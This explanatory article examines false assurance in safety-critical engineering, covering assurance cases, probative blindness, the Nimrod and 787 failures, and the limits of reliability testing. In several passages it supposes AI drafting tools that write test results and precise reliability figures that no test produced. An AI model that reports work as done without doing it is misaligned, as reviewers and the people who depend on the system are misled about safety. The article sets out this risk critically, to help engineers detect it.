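# False assurance from AI tools in defence, aerospace, cyber security and critical infrastructure

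## What assurance is and where AI tools enter the work

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the field's international vocabulary standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim about a system holds or will hold. People need those grounds before they depend on a system such as an aircraft's brakes, so engineers collect evidence beforehand, write down why it is enough, and submit the result to someone with the power to reject it. False assurance is confidence that the evidence does not justify. It has become a practical worry because engineers, security staff and analysts now use AI tools to draft many of the documents that support such confidence.

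Safety work can make a system safer, find out how safe it is, or show other people how safe it is. Fitting a second hydraulic pump makes an aircraft safer. *Probative Blindness* (2017), by the safety researchers Rae and Alexander, calls such work "ensurance". Engineers learn how long pumps last by running one until it breaks. Writing up the result for the regulator does neither of these things, but it may get the aircraft into service. One activity can serve all three purposes, as when a test reveals a fault, the designers fix it and the record goes to the reviewers. But a polished report can also persuade its readers without the aircraft becoming any safer or anyone learning more about it.

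### One claim about an aircraft brake controller

In 2011 SAE International, an engineers' association whose guidelines aircraft makers follow, published *Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*, a teaching example about the wheel brakes of an imaginary airliner with 300 to 350 seats. The example is tidier than real work, since SAE concedes that teams often develop the aircraft, its systems and their parts at the same time, but it is still a good way to see how the pieces fit. The central component is a computer, the brake controller, which turns the position of the pilots' pedals into electrical brake commands, prevents skids, and reports whether it is itself in working order. Such a computer failed on 21 May 1998, when an Airbus A320 had an accident after a logic disagreement inside its controller took away normal braking. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements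 Verification* (2016) uses this case as the basis for a study of the same kind of device.

The work starts with a hazard. Analysts take each function of the aircraft and ask what happens when it fails, in each phase of operation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*, guidance for defence projects, includes a table for the function of slowing down on the ground. If that function disappears without warning during landing or a rejected takeoff, the aircraft overruns the runway at high speed, and the analysts class the failure as catastrophic. During taxi the same failure ends in a low-speed bump against a terminal or a vehicle, which counts as major. A crew that knows of the problem before landing can choose a better airport and alert the emergency services, and the class drops from catastrophic to hazardous. (The ministry's table labels this last case "unannunciated" too,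 although a crew without a warning could hardly divert. It looks like a copying slip, and nothing in the neat layout gives it away.)

Engineers derive a safety requirement from the hazard. Wheel braking provides part of the aircraft's stopping power, and in SAE's example its total loss during landing or a rejected takeoff "shall be extremely remote". Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system*, put this at an average probability of roughly one in ten million per flight hour or less, down to one in a billion, where the stricter term "extremely improbable" begins to apply. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) describes it without numbers, as a failure that engineers do not expect in the life of each aircraft but that may happen a few times across all aircraft of the type.

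The requirement then shapes the design. The first version in SAE's example had one controller and one hydraulic circuit, backed by a pressurised reserve called an accumulator. An early safety assessment led the designers to also require at least two independent sources of hydraulic pressure and a two-channel controller with several braking modes. In the resulting design, the controller uses a "green" circuit to brake each of the eight wheels separately. If that circuit fails, the pilots brake the wheels in pairs through a "blue" circuit, which their pedals work mechanically. The accumulator feeds the blue circuit if its pump fails as well. When the controller signals that it is no longer valid, a valve cuts off the green pressure, and the drop in pressure causes a second valve to open the blue circuit.

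An engineer can test that changeover by putting the controller on a rig, making it fail, and recording whether the valve closed, how quickly, and which software version and equipment were used. This test is part of verification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks whether the engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system for its purpose.

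The test record and the design analysis go into a safety argument, and people who did not do the work check it for mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, note that how separate the checkers must be from the developers depends on how critical the system is. Another check can find errors even in material that many engineers have already read. Bozzano and colleagues, from Boeing and the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, rebuilt five versions of SAE's brake design as mathematical models, checked them with software, and found that one flaw affected more of the versions than SAE had reported.

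In the last step, acceptance, the acceptance authority decides whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. This authority, which ISO/IEC/IEEE call the "approval authority", is often the customer in a two-party contract and may be a government body in a regulated industry. No fixed form of document settles these questions. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on aircraft systems, describes acceptable ways of showing compliance and allows others, and the FAA presents its guidance as a supplement to "engineering and operational judgment".

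### Claim, argument and evidence

The safety argument in this example is an assurance case, also known as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/IEC/IEEE define the parts of an assurance case narrowly. They define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a precisely defined property, with limits on its value and the conditions and period for which it applies. "The brakes are safe" does not meet that definition, but "In landing and rejected takeoff, total loss of wheel braking has an average probability below one in ten million per flight hour" comes much closer, although a full claim would also specify the maintenance schedule and the service life.

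Evidence is the data that supports the claim, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. No single test can establish the brake claim, because one unit would have to run without a break for more than 1,100 years to complete ten million hours. The engineers therefore measure smaller things, and the reasoning that connects these measurements to the claim is the argument.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much weight the argument carries. Suppose that each of the two hydraulic supplies fails once in 10,000 flight hours, and leave the accumulator out. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is

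1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

which is ten times better than the requirement. Now suppose that one failure in a hundred takes out both supplies together, because a burst tyre cuts two pipes that run side by side. The chance of losing both is then at least

1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000

which is ten times worse than the requirement. The test data on the individual pumps are the same in both calculations. What changed is an assumption about where the pipes run, and a reviewer will find it only if somebody wrote it down.

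ISO/IEC/IEEE use the distinction in logic between valid and sound arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The optimistic calculation is valid, but if the pipes run side by side it is not sound, and more careful arithmetic or wording will not fix it.

Writing the case out in this form lets a reviewer challenge one piece at a time. *DesCert* (2022), a paper on designing software for certification, measures the strength of an assurance case by how easily a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws from the individual steps, without testing or analysing the whole system.

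### Integrity levels and the main standards

Engineers must provide more proof for a brake controller than for a cabin reading light. An integrity level expresses the difference. ISO/IEC/IEEE define it as the degree of confidence that a system meets a particular requirement for reducing risk. They distinguish this from the likelihood that the system meets the requirement, though the two are closely related. In practice, a higher level requires more demanding work, often with more independent checking. According to the companion standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2023), industry bodies, standards organisations and government agencies define the levels, and developers use them.

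Four standards recur across the sectors:

- DO-178C covers airborne software. Its levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety.
- IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in industry, with safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. The National Academies class it as a "horizontal" standard, one that follows a technology across industries.
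- ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, with levels from A to D.
- MIL-STD-882 is the US military's standard practice for system safety, from finding hazards to accepting the risk that remains.

Standards also limit how far engineers may rely on their tools. In the 2016 brake study, the researchers exported their design models with a program that was not yet qualified for this use, so they reviewed its output by hand against the original design.

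### Where AI tools come in

By 2025 and 2026, AI tools were in use across most of this chain, though the brake controller itself may contain no AI. Engineers use them for first drafts of hazard lists and requirements, and for code, tests, safety documents and the compliance papers that match a design to the clauses of a standard. Security staff use them to look for weaknesses and write up what they find. Intelligence analysts use them to summarise reports.

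In aviation, *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that writes hazard scenarios from records in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of voluntary incident reports. The tool produces a realistic narrative and a "callback", the part of a record that normally holds what a reporter told the database's staff in a follow-up conversation, although a generated scenario has no reporter and no such conversation took place. The paper treats the combination of circumstances in each scenario as context that can help engineers identify failure conditions, and leaves the failure conditions themselves to the hazard assessment.

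AI tools have also entered work in the other sectors. In defence, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, which gives its staff Google's Gemini model for unclassified work such as research and drafting. In critical infrastructure, Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, announced in July 2025 that they would use AI to assemble the engineering and safety reports that nuclear developers need for permits and licences. In cyber security, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced in January 2026 that the project would stop paying for vulnerability reports after receiving a large number of poor ones, many written by AI.

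The stage at which a tool enters the work matters. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify an implementation against its safety requirements. The failures they describe came earlier, in requirements that did not deal with every hazard, and sometimes in the hazard analysis itself. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, where the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. If that history is a guide, a model that drafts hazard lists deserves more suspicion than one that drafts code. Faulty code still has to get past reviews, static analysis and tests, which are slow and expensive but which the industry knows how to do, whereas no test will have been planned for a hazard missing from the list.

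### How a language model produces text

Most of these tools use a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers train the model by running it over enormous amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. They then train it further towards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Test reports often contain sentences like "all 48 test cases passed", so a model can write such a sentence, with a believable number in it, whether or not anyone has run a test.

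Readers of engineering documents have long treated a well-completed document as a rough sign that the work was done, since a person who could fill in a detailed test table had usually been involved in the test. A language model can easily fill in the same table without a test having been run. Many current tools can also run code, call a simulator or search a set of records, so their text may describe work that was actually done. The evidence for that work is the log of the run, with its inputs and software version. A reviewer who receives only the text cannot tell whether the test it describes took place.

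## False assurance: confidence without sufficient evidence

Safety documents misled readers long before language models could write them. Rae and Alexander trace this false assurance to safety work itself. They use the term "probative blindness" for a test, inspection or review that gives people more confidence than its findings about real problems can support. ("Probative" is a legal term for evidence that helps to prove something.) The term applies to a piece of work done by particular people at a particular time, so a method such as fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it, is not blind in itself. One team may use it to find a fatal flaw, while another may produce a long document without learning anything.

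Their definition requires that somebody carried out a specific safety activity, that they intended or believed it would provide new information about safety, and that the organisation's beliefs did not change afterwards. The relevant beliefs are those of the people who make decisions about designs and operations, who are often not the analysts.

This last element covers only activities that could not have changed anyone's mind. A good test of a sound brake valve also leaves beliefs unchanged, but it could have changed them. Rae and Alexander leave the truth of the belief out of the definition because people can usually judge it only in hindsight. The element also fits poorly when an AI-drafted report persuades a doubtful manager without good reason. This is clearly false assurance, but a strict reading of the three elements would exclude it from probative blindness because the manager's belief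 changed.

### Four accidents and their causes

Rae and Alexander drew their evidence from four accidents in which beliefs about safety had played a large part. They listed the safety activities in the official reports and removed those with another explanation: any that nobody carried out, that revealed a danger nobody acted on, that were never meant to reveal anything, or that had no bearing on the accident. They classed the rest as probatively blind.

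Two Boeing 787s had battery failures in January 2013, within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours. Years earlier, the battery's maker, GS Yuasa, had driven a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. From this single documented test, it concluded that the failure would not spread to other cells or start a fire. The test used a development unit, did not reach the battery's maximum operating temperature and did not fully reproduce the installation in the aircraft. Thales built its risk analysis on GS Yuasa's figures, Boeing reviewed the Thales analysis and the FAA reviewed Boeing's, but none of them found the weakness in the test evidence.

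Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, three laboratory tests showed that the cement for the well was unstable, but the people responsible blamed the tests. The crew then lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to check whether the cement was holding. When the pressure rose again, they attributed the rise to a previously unknown "bladder effect" and tried a different test, whose result they treated as a pass.

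After foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, far outside its validated range. Crater predicted dangerous damage. The engineers believed it overestimated damage, so they used their own judgement to lower the estimate. Their remaining doubts faded as the result passed up to the mission's managers. The fourth case is an Australian programme to insulate homes. Industry representatives told officials about deaths in New Zealand from installing foil insulation, but after several risk workshops the officials finished a risk register that left out workplace safety. Four people died, two of them by electrocution when metal staples touched foil.

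Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions behind such failures:

- The organisation already believes strongly that the system is safe. GS Yuasa had 14,000 similar cells in service without a runaway failure, and the crew of Deepwater Horizon celebrated seven years without a lost-time incident on the day of the blowout.
- People's concern moves from safety to compliance. The accident report on the 787 fire uses the word "compliance" 58 times and "risk" 18 times.
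- Success means finding no problems.
- Managers want certainty and an end to the matter.
- The analysts lack the skill, staff or information to do the work properly.
- Safety staff work apart from designers and operators.
- There is no time or money to fix whatever the work might reveal, or admitting a problem would embarrass someone.

They offer these as "cautious hypotheses". That caution seems right because all four projects ended in disaster, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how often the same conditions do no harm. The method also assumes that people acted reasonably on what they believed, so it cannot detect negligence.

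### Neighbouring problems and two hard cases

In the brake example, a valve has to close when the controller fails. A technician who records a reading of 210 milliseconds as 120 has made a factual error, but if the limit is one second, confidence in the valve is still justified. Conversely, people drew too strong a conclusion from the nail test, even though every figure from it may have been correct.

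False assurance differs from fraud in that it does not require an intention to deceive. It requires only that someone believes it, and everyone involved may be honest. An invented fact, such as a reference to a report that does not exist, is also different from false assurance, because a reviewer who looks for the report and cannot find it loses time but is no more confident than before. Compliance is harder to separate. A team can follow every clause of a standard and claim nothing more, but false assurance arises if a reader takes that compliance as proof of safety.

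Rae and Alexander treat a check that nobody made as a separate failing, since work that never took place cannot be blind. Readers can at least see from a gap in the test record that a test may be missing, but an AI model drafting the record can fill the gap with a plausible result. Somebody then reads about the missing test, approves the result and feels surer. Because that review did take place, it can be called blind.

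Suppose a model writes that a valve closed in time in all 50 trials. Nobody ran the trials, but the valve does close in time. The claim about the valve is true, but a reader who believes it because of those trials is right by luck. This is false assurance, because the model could have written the same sentence about a valve that sticks. It also causes a practical problem when the supplier changes the valve's seal, because engineers will compare the new results with those of trials that never happened.

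Suppose that engineers did run the trials, on production valves in realistic conditions, and that independent staff checked the work. Five years later, the valves begin to stick for an unforeseeable reason. The claim has proved false, but people were justified in their confidence at the time. Anyone who is rightly 95% sure of each of twenty claims should expect about one of them to fail. False assurance begins if reports of sticking valves come in and people remain as confident as before. Something similar happened with the shuttle, whose original design requirement allowed no debris to come off the external tank. A large amount came off on the first flight, and over the next two decades successive reviews closed the matter as acceptable.

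### How far a report should change a reader's mind

The value of a report depends on how often the same report would appear if the requirement had not been met. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that a controller meets a requirement, which is odds of 4 to 1. A report then arrives with the verdict "met". Under Bayes' rule, the engineer multiplies the odds by how often such reports appear when the requirement is met, divided by how often they appear when it is not.

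A demanding test produces "met" in 95% of true cases and 20% of false ones:

4 × 0.95/0.20 = 19

The odds are now 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. A lax process produces "met" in 98% of true cases and 90% of false ones:

4 × 0.98/0.90 ≈ 4.36

The probability that the requirement is met is about 81%, so the engineer has learned almost nothing. A reader who mistakes the lax report for the demanding one will think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the requirement is unmet when, based on the evidence, it is almost 1 in 5.

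A verdict of "not met" from the lax process would still lower the probability that a controller is sound to 44%, but fewer than four cases in a hundred would receive one. GS Yuasa's scans of finished 787 batteries look like a real example. The company rejected fewer than one battery in a hundred, and investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show the debris and wrinkles they were meant to detect.

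More documents help only if they contain new evidence. Three independent reports as good as the demanding one would raise the probability from 80% to 99.8%. If the second and third repeat the first, the probability rises only to 95%.

Nobody should attach such percentages to a real safety document. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating this kind of confidence would give practitioners trustworthy results. The paper criticises proponents for usually offering an illustrative example with a plausible answer, and the calculation above is only an example of that kind.

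### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an independent inquiry commissioned by the government. An extract in *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, records that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

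Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The aircraft had flown for 30 years, the people involved widely assumed that it was safe anyway, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Rae and Alexander quote its makers, who beforehand saw its purpose as supporting "the high level of corporate confidence in the safety of the Nimrod aircraft". A safety case written for that purpose will rarely conclude that the aircraft is unsafe. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. He made that judgement with hindsight, but the risks he describes were already present in the fleet.

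In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the faults of the military's safety cases, among them excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators, and audits that covered only process. He had proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep their writers thinking about danger. Rae and Alexander think renaming an established practice would cause confusion, but they agree the stated purpose affects what people find. Haddon-Cave noted in December 2009 that the ministry had accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

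### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT, thinks the problem goes beyond one bad document. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she takes "safety case" to mean an argument for why a system is safe, and objects that making such an argument invites confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this among her main criticisms. Regulators may develop the same bias. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Rae summarised Leveson's view as a worry that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be opposing them. In MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the text of a talk, Leveson uses Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which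 people write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson accepts the point about bias and says it is why the British and Australian offshore oil regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously. He faults Leveson for neglecting the regulator's role and argues that Nimrod was a seriously flawed model to rely on so heavily. He also argues that prescriptive rules are no easier to justify, since they amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe. He cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that Britain's offshore safety case rules had improved how companies identify hazards. For some companies, preparing the case was the first time they had examined their operations so systematically. Wilkinson helped build both regimes, so he knows how they work but is hardly neutral.

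Other defenders say that the bias is not unique to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on the same mailing list, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs for the FAA do not suffer from it too. Another contributor to the thread argued that any system is vulnerable if developers choose the evidence they show a regulator. The 787 suggests that the engineers Ladkin mentioned do have the problem. Boeing's authorised representatives and the FAA's own staff reviewed the battery assessment several times without noticing how little evidence supported it. This only partly helps the defence, because showing that other regimes share the weakness does not show that safety cases escape it.

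Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, also argues for writing safety cases, because the assumptions and judgements hidden in a body of evidence need to be set out and justified, particularly as developers know more about their products than regulators do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend that developers search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a piece of evidence, and record how they dealt with each one. That should reduce confirmation bias, though perhaps not remove it. According to Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, researchers have shown that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

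In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, the safety-case researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. They call the risk of confirmation bias credible, and they concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They say this is largely true of safety activities in general, because the effects are very hard to measure. So Leveson has identified a real danger, but nobody has shown that the alternatives to safety cases avoid it.

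### Whether AI tools make the problem worse

The argument that AI tools create false assurance has three premises: thorough-looking safety documents have become easy to produce, they are therefore no longer even a rough sign that somebody did the work behind them, and readers still treat them as one. If all three are true, people will have more confidence based on less evidence.

Drafting clearly takes less effort than it used to, and one result is the large number of poor vulnerability reports sent to the curl project. Writing is only part of the work, though, and a rig test, for example, still needs a rig. Engineers who save two weeks on a report could spend them on testing, but a manager may bring the deadline forward instead. Habli and colleagues also raise the possibility that safety cases work by making engineers understand their systems better, and that this might not happen if software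 did the writing. They were discussing automation in general and present the idea as something for researchers to investigate.

Polish was probably never good evidence of sound analysis. The flawed Nimrod safety case took years and a good deal of money. On Deepwater Horizon, a 472-page risk assessment covered only the control system of the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency, and analysts had not considered the buckled pipe that stopped it from working. AI tools could make polish even weaker evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a thorough-looking report used to accompany 90% of the systems that engineers had properly tested and 30% of those they had not. A reader who was 80% confident that a system had been properly tested could become 92% confident on seeing such a report. If AI tools change those shares to 95% and 85%, the same report justifies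 only 82% confidence.

The least certain premise is that correct format will continue to impress readers. Rae and Alexander observe that preoccupation with format, especially where the notation is complicated, can distract both authors and reviewers from the content. But they studied documents written before language models, and people who know that a machine can produce such a document may read it with more suspicion. Curl's maintainers learned to do this, but they could quickly check whether a reported vulnerability was a real flaw in the code. Someone who approves a safety analysis may wait years for a rare failure to expose a mistake. In the meantime, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, makes suspicion less likely.

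A reader who discounts every polished report will also discount those from engineers who did run the test.

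## Unsupported precision: numbers with no measurement behind them

A number can be easier to check than the prose around it, because it implies a minimum amount of measurement. Suppose a report says that 50 trials showed a brake controller's valve to be 99.97% reliable. Fifty trials can produce only multiples of 2%, such as 98% or 100%, so they can't have produced that figure. Even 50 successes out of 50 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the valve closes at least 94% of the time. To support 99.97% at the same confidence, the engineers would need almost 10,000 trials without a failure.

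The figure in that report is an example of unsupported precision, a number stated more exactly than any measurement, model or data behind it can justify. A language model can generate "99.97%" as easily as "fairly reliable".

### What a reviewer needs to know about a number

Precision is how finely someone states a number, or how closely repeated measurements agree. Accuracy is how close a stated or measured number is to the true value. If a valve takes 210 milliseconds to close and a logger with a faulty clock records 187.42, 187.44 and 187.43, the readings are precise but inaccurate. Uncertainty is the range in which the true value could reasonably lie, given the measurements and their known weaknesses.

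If a well-calibrated analyst says "I am 90% sure" a hundred times, about ninety of those statements should turn out right. Readers can't judge calibration from a single statement, so a lone "95% confident" in a report is worth little without a record of how the same person or tool did before.

Before relying on the figure of 210 milliseconds, a reviewer needs to know:

- which test record it comes from
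- how the engineers measured it, for example from the electrical command to the first movement of the valve or to the loss of pressure
- how many valves they tested, and how many times
- the temperature, hydraulic pressure and software version
- the interval around the figure, such as 195 to 225 milliseconds, and how sure they are that it contains the true value

Any of these can change what the figure means. Hydraulic fluid thickens in the cold, so a valve that closes in 210 milliseconds in a warm laboratory may be much slower after hours at high altitude.

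Research on safety work also contains unsupported numbers. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, that engineers who start from an AI draft spend most of their time checking what it contains and too little looking for what it leaves out. The paper cites studies of automation for the general tendency. It also says that checking takes 60 to 70 percent of the effort, which Siddique calls an estimate and does not support with measurements of safety engineers. The tendency may well be real, but a manager who based a staffing plan on those percentages would be treating an estimate as a measurement. The paper also mentions tool vendors and consultants who claim that AI cuts certification effort by 60 to 80 percent. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know which projects the figure comes from and what the vendor compared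 them with.

### How long it takes to test for a rare failure

Some numbers are beyond any practical test. Suppose that a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). Engineers who run it for T hours and see no failure would like to conclude that the rate is below λ, but a worse system might have survived by luck. To keep the probability of that below a chosen level α, they need

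e^(−λT) ≤ α, and therefore T ≥ −ln(α)/λ

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and −ln(α) is about 4.6. The time needed depends on the rate they want to demonstrate:

| Failure rate per hour | Failure-free test time for one unit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 hours, about six months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 hours, about 53 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 46 million hours, about 5,300 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 4.6 billion hours, about 526,000 years |

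Even at 50% confidence, which is no better than a coin toss, the last row comes to about 79,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied the same model of random failure to a stricter case, a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that a test of one unit would take, on average, ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, to reach its first failure. With 10,000 units running side by side, it would still take 114 years, and they noted that the cost of fault-tolerant systems rarely allows more than ten units.

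Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar limit through Bayes' rule. Suppose that an engineer starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

T/(T + t)

When t equals T, this is one half. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of getting through the next year. An engineer can justify better odds only by starting with a stronger belief, perhaps from experience with similar systems or from an analysis of the design. That can be reasonable, but most of the final number then comes from the starting belief, so a reviewer needs to see the grounds for it. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that a numerical requirement needs a rigorous demonstration, and that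 developers do not usually provide one for software in the most critical roles.

Butler and Finelli examined several apparent ways round the limit. One is to extrapolate from the faults already found and removed. In an earlier experiment, six stages of debugging had reduced a program's probability of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the programmers would reach the required level after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

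Another is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail in the same hour is around one in ten billion. But if the teams have made some of the same mistakes, two versions might fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure at all, and the engineers would then believe the system is over 300 times more reliable than it is. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is the same problem as with the two hydraulic pipes, except that engineers can't physically inspect a program to see what its versions share.

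Slow systems are a partial exception. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives about 1.3 years of testing for the same target. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and systems that receive inputs less often generally take longer to process each one.

Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that doing so helps show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He doubts that this would be practical in every case, so he thinks standards are unlikely to require it and teams that only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His view is compatible with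 Littlewood's finding, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". The dispute is mostly about how many useful systems need only modest reliability.

Service experience can demonstrate lower failure rates than testing can, but only after people have begun to depend on the system. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would collect 46 million hours in about 15 years. That might be enough for the brake requirement of one in ten million, provided that nobody changed the software during that time. For a requirement of one in a billion, the fleet would need more than 1,500 years.

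If an AI tool writes that the brake software fails less than once in a billion hours, a reviewer knows without opening the test log that no software test established that figure. The tool may have multiplied figures for separate components, in which case the reviewer should ask why their failures are independent. For hardware there is often a good answer, such as separate power supplies. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing systems with this calculation in mind, using few interacting components and keeping the interactions between their failures simple. Or the tool may have copied the requirement. "The failure rate shall be below one in a billion" is a target, but changing "shall be" to "is" makes it read as a result, and the change is easy to miss in a fluent summary.

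### A single confidence figure for a whole argument

Some researchers have tried to calculate a single figure for how confident a reader should be in an entire assurance case. In the sceptical investigation mentioned earlier, Graydon and Holloway of NASA took twelve published proposals and altered the proponents' own examples. They could make every method give an implausible answer.

In a simplified example with invented figures, an argument covers 100 hazards, and the reviewers are 99% confident that the designers have dealt with each one. Averaging these values gives 99%. If one hazard has no evidence and its value drops to zero, the average is still 98%, although that hazard might destroy the aircraft. Multiplying the values would give zero and reveal the gap. But when all 100 hazards are at 99%, multiplication gives only 37%. Sorting the same hazards into ten groups, with 99% for each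 group, would raise the result to 90% without any change to the engineering.

Some people still want a figure because the decisions are partly numerical. An authority choosing between two designs, or deciding whether another year of testing is worth the money, gets little help from "high confidence". Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities in their method, but they first require the argument to be logically sound and the doubts about it to be recorded. The probabilities can then help show where the evidence is weak. The soundness requirement deals with the missing hazard, because a gap in the argument counts as a defect whatever the total, but it does not address where the individual values come from. If a language model supplied the 99% for each hazard, the total is still calculated from guesses.

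### Risk scores from language models

Engineers often score hazards in a failure mode and effects analysis, a table that lists the ways each part could fail and what would follow. In a common version, they rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. A sticking valve might get 8 × 3 × 5 = 120. If a colleague rates the frequency as 4, the product becomes 160, and a team that acts on everything above 150 will redesign the valve. The product is not a measurement, although its three digits make it look like one, because the ratings are only ranks. A frequency rating of 4 does not mean that a failure happens twice as often as one rated 2.

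Collier and colleagues, in *How Good Are Large Language Models at Product Risk Assessment?*, had ChatGPT fill in such tables and do other tasks for six consumer products, then surveyed product safety professionals about the results. The model was better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at the other tasks, where the researchers found errors and inconsistencies. Siddique summarises the result as adequate performance in naming hazards and weak performance in risk assessment that depends on numbers. Consumer products are very different from aircraft brakes, and the model is now old, so the study is better evidence of which tasks are difficult for models than of how difficult those tasks are today.

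The difficulty is likely to last. Plenty of public text describes how valves stick, but how often a particular valve sticks depends on its maker, its maintenance and its duty cycle. The records that could show this are usually private. Siddique points out that companies restrict access to incident databases because of liability and intellectual property. Severity also depends on circumstances. In Siddique's example, an unexpected arm movement by a robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. A model that has no information about the failure records or the setting will still return a score between 1 and 10 if the table requires one.

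### Whether a model knows how sure it is

Users can ask a model how confident it is in an answer, but the confidence it states is generated text, like the answer itself. Researchers test stated confidence by asking the model many questions with known answers, grouping its replies by confidence and checking how often each group is right. They can also use the model's token probabilities, which may differ from its stated confidence.

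OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) measured these probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was less than one percentage point after the initial training on text, and about seven points after further training towards answers that people prefer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. The first models tested got fewer than one in ten questions right and had calibration errors above 70%, so they were typically very sure of wrong answers. Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly, and the figures should not be applied to the models of late 2026. They do show that a model that is well calibrated on material it handles easily can be badly calibrated on questions at the limit of its knowledge, such as those about a novel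 design.

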